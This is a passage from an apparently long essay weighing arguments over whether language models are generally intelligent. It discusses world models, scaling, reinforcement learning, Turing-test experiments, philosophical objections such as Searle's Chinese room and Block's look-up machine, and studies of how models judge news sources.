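LeCun wants to build a system around a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. The system would learn most of this by watching video. It couldn't predict every pixel, because in a video of a tree in the wind, for example, nobody could predict exactly how thousands of leaves will move. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore converts each stretch of video into a more abstract description and learns to predict the description of a part it hasn't seen. That description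 can omit the movements of the leaves but include the fact that the tree is still standing.

The system plans by generating several possible actions, predicting the result of each and choosing the one whose result is closest to its goal. In his conversation with Manyika, published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun suggests using this method to find the right properties for a chemical compound, to treat patients and to control factories.

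Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot arm recordings to teach it the effects of the arm's movements. They then used it to control arms in laboratories where it had never been trained, giving it pictures of the desired result. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. That's impressive for so little robot data, but the task is far simpler than what human intelligence can do. The result shows that the approach works for some tasks, but it doesn't rule out language models getting further with theirs.

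Some researchers who share LeCun's interest in the physical world doubt that video is enough. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in its chapter on robots and other systems with bodies that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, and that systems with bodies can test and revise their ideas of what causes what. V-JEPA 2's 62 hours with the robot arm fit this view, since video alone didn't teach the model what the arm's movements do. But the chapter also says a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes.

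### Sutton and Chollet

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also thinks language models are the wrong approach, but his reason is nearly the opposite of that of critics who want to build more human knowledge into AI. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding into machines, and that this approach keeps losing to search and learning, which are general methods that make use of more computation. His examples include chess and Go.

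Many people who build language models took the essay as support for their work, but Sutton disagrees. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen. In his view, the model gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong, and it has no goal that would make one outcome better than another. He granted that such models use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also depend on a vast stock of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

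Sutton's description fits the first stage of training, when the model only imitates text. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because a model rewarded for solving arithmetic problems correctly has a goal of sorts and gets feedback on its answers. Sutton can reply that people choose these problems and that the learning ends when training does. Whether the end of learning matters for practical work depends on how much a model can do with notes and other forms of memory.

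In *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet objects that language models store answers and patterns that match familiar wordings. One of his examples is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does best to switch. Models trained on many instances of the puzzle tended to recommend switching even when it was altered so that switching made no sense, for example by making the doors glass. Developers then corrected the particular prompts that failed. Chollet compares this to whack-a-mole, and says more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers.

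Chollet thinks that a better system would combine neural networks with a search for short programs. A network would suggest promising programs, and the search would assemble and test them. A program that solves a puzzle exactly will still work when the numbers change, while a partly remembered pattern may not. But a transformer could in principle learn such a program, because it can carry out any algorithm if it writes out the steps. His objection is therefore about what training produces, and new models could prove him wrong.

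### The case for scaling and reinforcement learning

Defenders of language models rely mainly on how predictably the models have improved. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. When they increased model size and the amount of data together, the loss fell along a smooth curve as computation rose more than a million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about 11%.

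This means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Sceptics see severely diminishing returns. Optimists answer that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability, because a model that has already learned grammar and common facts can lower its loss further only by learning harder things, such as how an argument will end. The curve can't settle this, since it measures prediction rather than intelligence. The improvement also can't continue indefinitely through training on human writing, because the largest models already train on most of the freely available text.

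Reinforcement learning offers a way around the shortage of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with R1-Zero. The company took a model that had been trained only to continue text, gave it problems in mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct final answers, without showing it examples of how to reason. On problems from a difficult American school competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to go back over its own work, a way of correcting errors that LeCun's formula leaves out.

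Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems, so they could already produce the right answers before the training. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original model couldn't, however often the original tried. The two findings are compatible, because short training may mostly select among existing methods, while longer training may build new ones.

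### What AI researchers thought in 2025

People who think that scaling will fail often cite a survey that AAAI published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions about. Some 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose AI with a body. The 76% is therefore a share only of the people who answered the question on AGI, who may not be typical of the field. AAAI warns of this bias in its chapter on AI with a body.

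The question is also broader than many summaries suggest, because it covers all current approaches, not only language models. It is about making them larger, not changing them, so someone could give the majority's answer and still expect a language model with one new component to succeed. In the section on reasoning, about 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. The report also contains no general scepticism about machines. According to its chapter on AI with a body, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to systems that match or exceed people.

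The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, as the first models trained to reason at length were coming out. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. These results weaken the case that current methods were close to their limit in early 2025. They don't show that the 76% were wrong, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and it's unclear whether the new training scales up an old approach or is a new one.

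### Which design did the critics mean?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on Chollet's test of novel puzzles. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and speculated that it searched among possible chains of thought, much as he had recommended. Researchers at OpenAI described o3's predecessor as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning. The result supported Chollet's criticism of plain language models if he was right about the search, but counted against it if OpenAI's researchers were right.

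A model that can run code doesn't have to track the cups itself. It can write a short program to do so, and the harness will run it through a million swaps without a mistake. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) describes theoretical work on such systems, in which the same fixed model can have more or less computational power depending on its external memory and on how the software manages the model's input text.

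Search can also make up for errors when a reliable checker can recognise a right answer. If a model gets a 100-step answer right 37% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 99% chance of getting at least one right. With 500 steps and a success rate of 0.7%, ten attempts raise the chance only to about 6%, so search can't replace a low error rate or the correction of errors along the way. Without a reliable checker, search may not help at all.

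The limits on a single pass are therefore weak evidence about the limits of a system that writes out its reasoning, runs programs and checks the results. LeCun would say, fairly, that such a system is no longer a pure LLM, but then his verdict on pure LLMs doesn't apply to most of the systems people now use. Adding parts does less to answer Sutton's complaint, because the notes that a harness saves don't change the model's weights.

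## The case that language models are already intelligent

Language models could already be intelligent even if their design limits what they can become. People who think they are intelligent point mainly to what the models can do, and began making this argument in earnest when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

That month, researchers at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long report on an early version of GPT-4 that could process only text. In one test, they asked it for code that would draw a unicorn, and the drawing was crude but recognisable. They then deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to add it back, which it did, placing it on the unicorn's head. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI.

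Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further later that year in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in Noema. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because programmers could give it loops and conditional instructions. The first language models were likewise already general, they wrote, though later ones will be much better. However, "general-purpose" has an exact meaning for computers, based on Turing's idea of a universal machine. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied that idea to intelligence, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Without an equivalent definition for intelligence, we can't use the comparison to decide how general a mind has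 to be.

### Humans as the standard

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks give the fullest version of the argument in their *Nature* article. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't give an exact threshold, because any would be arbitrary. They take humans as the clearest example of general intelligence and set aside the view that nothing has it.

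In their view, general intelligence requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing well in those areas, not merely producing something that looks relevant.

Chen and colleagues argue that, because humans are the standard, a machine shouldn't need qualities that individual humans lack to count as generally intelligent. Experts make mistakes even in their own fields, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect. It also doesn't need every ability, since people aren't less intelligent for lacking an octopus's ability to control its eight arms independently. Chen and colleagues also think a system could be generally intelligent without working like a human brain or being superintelligent.

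Chen and his co-authors then argue that we recognise intelligence in other people by talking to them and seeing what problems they can solve, not by looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Their evidence for intelligence in language models includes conversation, olympiad medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later supported.

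Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. A doctor reasons this way when she diagnoses measles from a fever and a rash. General intelligence best explains how a person can talk sensibly, solve physics problems and write a poem, so they think it also best explains how a language model does these things.

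But by their own definition, general intelligence is an ability to do tasks. If that is all it is, a long enough list of successes establishes it directly. We need to infer a hidden cause only if general intelligence is something that produces the successes, and then something else might have produced them. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument depends on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state or ability is what it does. This objection applies to the argument from the definition, but less to the inference from successes, because someone can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence without thinking that intelligence consists of behaviour.

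The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and his co-authors also slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could have some general intelligence without reaching the human level, so evidence of general intelligence isn't automatically evidence of AGI.

### The Turing-test experiment

Some of their evidence about conversation comes from an experiment at their own university, the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. (This Bergen is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not Leon Bergen, the linguist who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results and adds a longer version of the test.

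The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as an interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with the human witness and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. A round lasted up to five minutes and typically contained only eight messages.

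Some of the models received a persona prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others received only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background on the game and recent news. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older language model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system as the human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

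| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
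| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The 15-minute test had 205 new participants, and a typical conversation with each witness ran to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the test used GPT-5. The result shows that a language model can still pass when interrogators have three times as long, although GPT-5's lower score can't show how the extra ten minutes would have affected GPT-4.5.

Interrogators were right only 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, far below the maximum of 70% that Turing predicted. They were right about 64% of the time without those instructions, so his prediction still came true, though about 25 years late.

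GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally well, which is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain chemistry, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. They were also right more often than usual when they chose a witness because the witness didn't know something.

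Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. They don't think the persona prompt makes the result a mere trick, because each model had to seem more human than a real person about half the time. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that they can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. The experiment is good evidence that models can hold a short conversation, which is all Chen and his co-authors need it to show for the lowest of their three tiers.

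### Replies that rest on argument

Several of the objections that Chen and colleagues answer are about what intelligence requires, and no test of a language model could settle them.

Critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and his co-authors reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking could walk and use his hands normally until he was about 20, so his case shows that someone can stay intelligent after losing most movement, not that they could have become intelligent without a body. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story adds that their article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, and then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Chen and his co-authors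 could answer that their definition requires only *almost* all cognitive tasks, but they would then need a reason for leaving out the ones that involve controlling a body.

Models also rarely act until a user asks them to. Chen and colleagues compare them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They think we would call it intelligent even though it never sets its own goals. Will Conner replies that a *generally* intelligent system may have to form new goals when it meets a new situation. The Oracle example doesn't refute this, because a system could answer questions intelligently and still be helpless at everything else.

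A third complaint is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good as one who took a year. That is right about chess skill, but many people would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. They also point out that evolution prepared children's brains over billions of years, much as training prepares a model. But evolution can't have passed on anything like a library, since the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte. It must have passed on mostly good ways of growing and learning, which language models may lack.

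Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently present something false. Chen and colleagues say that hallucination is becoming less common, and argue that it wouldn't rule out intelligence anyway, because people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A contributor to Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can say roughly which topics they are likely to get wrong, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers can check this by asking models how confident they are and comparing that with how often they are right. A poor result would be a good reason not to rely on a model, but some intelligent people are also badly overconfident.

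### Replies that rest on evidence

Other objections lead to predictions. The "stochastic parrot" objection is that language models only recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, so they must fail on truly new problems. Chen and his co-authors think the models' results in mathematics and science increasingly count against this. Their reply would fail if those results depended on problems the models had already seen. According to Johnson's account of the article, Leon Bergen also admits that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

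Another objection is that language models have no world model. Chen and colleagues say that a system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A language model that can say that a wine glass would break if dropped on a stone floor, but not on a mattress, meets this standard in a small way. This is easy to test, but a system might answer many such questions from sentences it remembers. Researchers have looked for better evidence inside the models.

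Critics also say that language models know only words. The article replies that the patterns in human language are rich enough "to encode much of the structure of reality itself", and many models now train on images too. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, one contributor says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, which leave out the unwritten reasons that often decide a case. This is a plausible limit on what text can teach, but law students have general intelligence too, so the models seem to be missing knowledge more than intelligence.

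### Häggström's charge of a double standard

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks many people judge machines by a standard they would never apply to one another. *Are large language models intelligent?* (Häggström, 2023) begins by inviting the reader to test whether Häggström himself is intelligent. In the test question, Michael is looking at the most famous painting in a famous French museum, and the artist reminds him of a cartoon character from his childhood. Which country does the thing that the character usually holds come from?

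In the answer Häggström presents, the painting is the *Mona Lisa*, Leonardo da Vinci shares his name with one of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and that turtle carries a katana, which comes from Japan. Most readers would call this reasoning in several steps. Häggström then reveals that the answer came from PaLM, a language model Google built in 2022, and asks why that should change anyone's verdict.

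He accepts that there could be a good argument that language models can't be intelligent, but it would have to avoid showing that people can't be intelligent too. He thinks the usual arguments fail this test. One is that language models consist of multiplications and other simple operations, none of which is intelligent, but brains consist of atoms, which aren't intelligent either. Another is that training adjusts a model to predict the next word, but natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and it doesn't follow that a road-safety adviser who tells people to wear seat belts is only trying to have children.

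Some say that a model can't reason about chairs because it has never seen or touched one. Häggström replies that he can think about the Big Bang without having experienced it. A critic could respond that he built up to the Big Bang from things he had experienced. Häggström answers that people don't have direct access to chairs either, only access through light, sound and nerve signals, just as a model has access through text. That is true, but the difference between these sources may matter, because someone who doubts what they see can pick up the chair and check, while a model that has only text can't.

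Häggström defends language models against several popular arguments that they lack intelligence by showing that the same arguments would also rule out intelligence in humans. This leaves open whether the models are intelligent, as he partly acknowledges by asking critics for a better argument.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues on Daily Nous that the double standard can be reasonable. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If they knew that a large team had spent years making convincing imitations, they would be right to look more closely. Similarly, he says, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should affect what we infer from that text.

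Suppose people who understand a subject pass an exam in it 90% of the time, and people who don't understand it pass 1% of the time. A pass is then 90 times as likely with understanding as without it. A language model that has already read most of the answers might pass 60% of the time without understanding anything, which would make a pass only 1.5 times as likely with understanding as without it. If the questions were new, a pass would be much stronger evidence of understanding. Maudlin's point therefore justifies giving machines harder and newer tests than people, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results. Maudlin himself, however, thinks that no output, however good, could be enough on its own.

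### Cappelen and Dever's defence of AI cognition

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for a stronger conclusion, the "Whole Hog Thesis", that systems like ChatGPT really do understand, know, believe, desire and intend things. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

They begin with ordinary descriptions of what a chatbot does, such as that it answered a question or suggested a restaurant. They then argue that having some mental abilities implies having others. If ChatGPT answers a question about the capital of Australia, it knows the capital, and if it knows the capital, it has a belief about it. If it acts, it has intentions. They call this approach evidential rather than functionalist because they don't start from a theory of what a mind is.

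Much of the argument depends on its first step, that chatbots literally answer questions. A recorded message can answer a caller's question about opening hours, but nobody thinks the recording knows anything. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are only speaking loosely when we say that chatbots answer questions. They could say that a recording doesn't really answer because, unlike a chatbot, it can't deal with a follow-up question. But their argument would then depend on how flexible the chatbot is, which is the same evidence that Chen and his co-authors use.

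Cappelen and Dever also criticise two common ways of arguing against AI cognition. Some critics commit the "Just an X" fallacy: they describe a system's low-level workings and conclude that it can't think because it is "just" a next-word predictor. Others play what Cappelen and Dever call a "Game of Lacks", naming something that models supposedly lack, such as a body or a connection between words and the world, and saying cognition is impossible without it. For each supposed lack, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have the thing or that cognition doesn't need it, often by pointing to people who manage without it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reply to the argument that training on next-word prediction can't produce anything as complex as cognition.

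*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) starts from philosophical theories and checks whether language models satisfy them. Most theories of belief and desire require internal representations and a tendency to act on them. The paper takes language models' behaviour in games to suggest the rich plans of action that beliefs and desires would require. This claim is more cautious than the Whole Hog Thesis, and it is definite enough for critics to test.

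### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

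Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to TechSpot (2026), this was his second such announcement of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says that several of the ten abilities Marcus asks for in a bet on AGI look more like superintelligence.

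OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but still said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

OpenAI sells access to Astra, and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so both companies benefit if customers believe that AGI has arrived. That is a good reason to give their announcements no weight, though it doesn't make them false. Commercial interests can also raise the standard for AGI. Chen and his co-authors complain that industry leaders often ask for perfect reliability or instant learning because these would be profitable, although no human has either.

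### What else could explain the performance

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate between people who credit the models' success to humanlike abilities and people who credit it to shallow pattern matching. The inference that the models have general intelligence succeeds only if general intelligence explains the evidence better than pattern matching and several other possibilities do.

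A language model might give good answers because it has stored them. Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table, with a reply listed for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This refutes the idea that intelligence consists only of giving good answers, but good answers can still be evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build such a table. It would need a reply for each of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, since an unintelligent system might produce the same answers more compactly. He is right that it might, but a model with a trillion weights can't be a table of that kind, so its defenders and critics have to examine how it produces its answers more compactly.

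A model could also have stored the answers to a particular test, which takes far less room. This is plausible whenever the questions were online before training, and researchers can rule it out by testing the model on new questions.

It is harder to rule out that language models only match patterns. Some contributors to the Leiter Reports discussion say that the models can only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. One of them adds that most of what people do, including in science, is interpolation too. Another contributor replies that the distinction is hard to apply because texts vary in so many ways that almost every new one lies outside the range of the training examples in some respect. Nearly everything a model does would then count as extrapolation. He thinks it is more useful to ask which methods a model has learned, and to test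 whether it uses them by altering its internal workings.

Some of the intelligence could also belong to people. One contributor says that the software only aggregates people's writing, and that those people are intelligent and the software isn't. But students also learn from other people's writing, and we still credit them when they can apply it to a new case. Human help during the task is a more serious problem for the inference. If a mathematician reads twenty attempted proofs from a model and publishes the only good one, the mathematician has done some of the work. A related complaint is that "it" has no clear meaning in the question "Is it intelligent?", because the company decides where one model ends and the next begins. The solution is to specify which weights, prompt and harness were tested, and how people helped.

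Another contributor complains that comparisons with humans ignore the models' huge memory and energy supply. He likens them to firing a projectile from a cannon, noting that it travels like a bird, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy works against anyone who looks only at results. But an aeroplane also uses far more energy than a bird, and it does fly, so energy use can't be what distinguishes flight from a cannon shot. A cannonball differs from birds and aeroplanes because it can't change course or stay up, and anyone could discover this by testing whether it can do more than follow its arc.

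A language model could have many separate skills and no ability to handle tasks that those skills don't cover. Chen and his co-authors rely on the breadth of models' abilities to rule this out, since one general ability is a simpler explanation than thousands of unrelated skills. But developers train models on thousands of kinds of task, so a large collection of skills is roughly what we should expect even without general intelligence. The two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that nobody trained the model for, and Marcus and his colleagues doubt that benchmark scores show how a model would do on those.

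## The case that language models are not intelligent

In 1637, Descartes argued that conversation could reliably distinguish a person from a machine. A machine might utter certain words when touched in a certain place, but it could never arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that he considered this ability the only reliable outward sign of thought. Language models now have this ability, so anyone who denies that they are intelligent has to explain why the sign is misleading. Some explanations would hold however well models performed, while others depend on failures that a better model might not have.

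### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses well without intelligence. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

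This machine, like the look-up table Maudlin described, would be far too big to build. But Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

This leaves the question about language models open. A model must work out most of its answers in some other way, which may or may not be intelligent. Evidence about what happens inside the model could settle the question, but better conversation couldn't.

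### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The rules tell him which shapes to write in response to which others, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. A computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The argument still has defenders, and *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) uses it to support the view that human thought is more than computation.

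The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment Chinese room argument* describes chatbots as the Chinese room made real, with the training text as a filing cabinet and the learned probabilities as the instructions. That isn't quite how they work, because a model can't consult its training text once it has been trained. Someone doing the work of a model with 100 billion weights by hand would need about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token (a word or part of one), which would take more than 6,000 years at one a second. It's no surprise that this person wouldn't understand the text they were producing, just as a single nerve cell doesn't understand English.

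The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that he would be running a second set of abilities that he can't access. If someone asked in Chinese about his favourite food, the answer might be dumplings even if Searle disliked them.

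Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulation of a pocket calculator does add, and if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, it is more like adding than like getting wet. Understanding might be different, especially if it requires conscious experience. In that case, a system could be intelligent without understanding anything.

If Searle was right, his argument would apply even to a program that never made a mistake. No test result could refute the argument, and chatbots' mistakes don't support it. It would also apply to a perfect computer simulation of a brain, so it isn't specifically about language models. Searle thought that brains are machines and that another machine with the same causal powers could think too, so he didn't rule out artificial minds altogether.

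### Feser on the nature of intellect

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) accuses Chen and his co-authors of begging the question. He says that anyone trying to establish that AI is intelligent must first make clear what intelligence would be and how we could tell that AI has it.

Edward Feser is a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, who understood the intellect as the power to grasp universal concepts and reason with them. In earlier work, he defended an argument by the philosopher James Ross that nothing purely physical can have this power, because nothing purely physical has an exact meaning. Catholic Answers' *Can AI Become Just Like Man* gives a popular version of the argument.

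A pocket calculator with room for eight digits illustrates the idea. It gives the right sum if the sum fits and an error message if it doesn't. It could be adding with a limited display, or it could be perfectly calculating a different function, one that equals the sum up to 99,999,999 and "error" after that. In Ross's view, nothing in the circuits determines which function it is calculating, and people settle the question by deciding what the calculator is for. But a person who thinks about addition means addition, even for numbers too long to write down. Ross concluded that such thinking can't be wholly physical.

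One reply is that the same problem arises for people. Everything that anyone has said or done with numbers also fits many functions besides addition. Saul Kripke, who published a similar example in 1982, presented it as a puzzle about what people mean. Ross and Feser answer that we can't coherently doubt that we really add and reason, because we would have to reason to doubt it. Even if that is right, they still need to show that no physical arrangement, including a system's connections to its surroundings and to other people, could fix what a thought means.

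This argument applies to every purely physical machine, and no level of performance could refute it. But even if it is correct, a machine could still outperform people at every task, just as a calculator gets sums right even if it only produces the same outputs as addition.

### Benchmarks and flexibility

In a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus agree with Block that similar behaviour can come from different processes. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also do this with photographs they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the pigeons had trained on.

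They say AGI originally meant robust ability across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the term. They think models fall short of the original standard because models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and correct their work. They were writing in early 2026, when models had solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but they argue that these proofs mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

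They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about intelligence, because businesses can be slow to adopt even a very capable system.

Although Marcus and his co-authors criticise people who judge intelligence by behaviour, the shortcomings they list are mostly things that models can't do. We also know the limits of pigeons partly because they fail at other tasks. Their argument therefore supports using harder and more varied tests, rather than concluding that no test could reveal intelligence. A model that worked reliably and without help on unfamiliar tasks for months would refute most of their case.

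### How people and models judge news sources

As direct evidence that models reach their answers differently from people, Marcus and his co-authors cite a study Quattrociocchi co-wrote. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) first gave six models the text of the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers asked each model to label every site reliable or unreliable, without defining these words, and compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by fixed criteria.

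The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. Some did much worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned to the right. Loru and colleagues suspect this is because extreme language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so models learn to reject legitimate sites that share some of the vocabulary.

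The researchers then gave models only a site's web address. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed sites and false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. So the models could make most of these judgements from what they already associated with the name, without reading the page. A person who recognises a newspaper's name can do the same, so this doesn't show that the models lack judgement.

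In the second part of the study, 50 Italian speakers with no fact-checking training followed the same procedure as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people and the agents each chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. They looked at a site's home page and up to two articles, rated the site on each criterion, and decided whether it was reliable. The comparison covered 27 Italian-language sites.

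People and agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually had ownership transparency in their top three, meaning that a site clearly discloses who owns and funds it. People rarely chose it, often ranked it last, and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The two groups largely agreed about which sites were unreliable, but the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. People's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's.

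Marcus and his co-authors present this as a case of models matching people's verdicts while using different criteria. But the models matched the experts' verdicts best. Loru and colleagues also note that professional fact-checkers look at who owns a site, so on this criterion the agents resembled experts more than the volunteers did. The researchers think that the models rely on associations between words while people reason about content. Their evidence is indirect, because it consists mostly of rankings and of keywords that the models gave to explain their labels.

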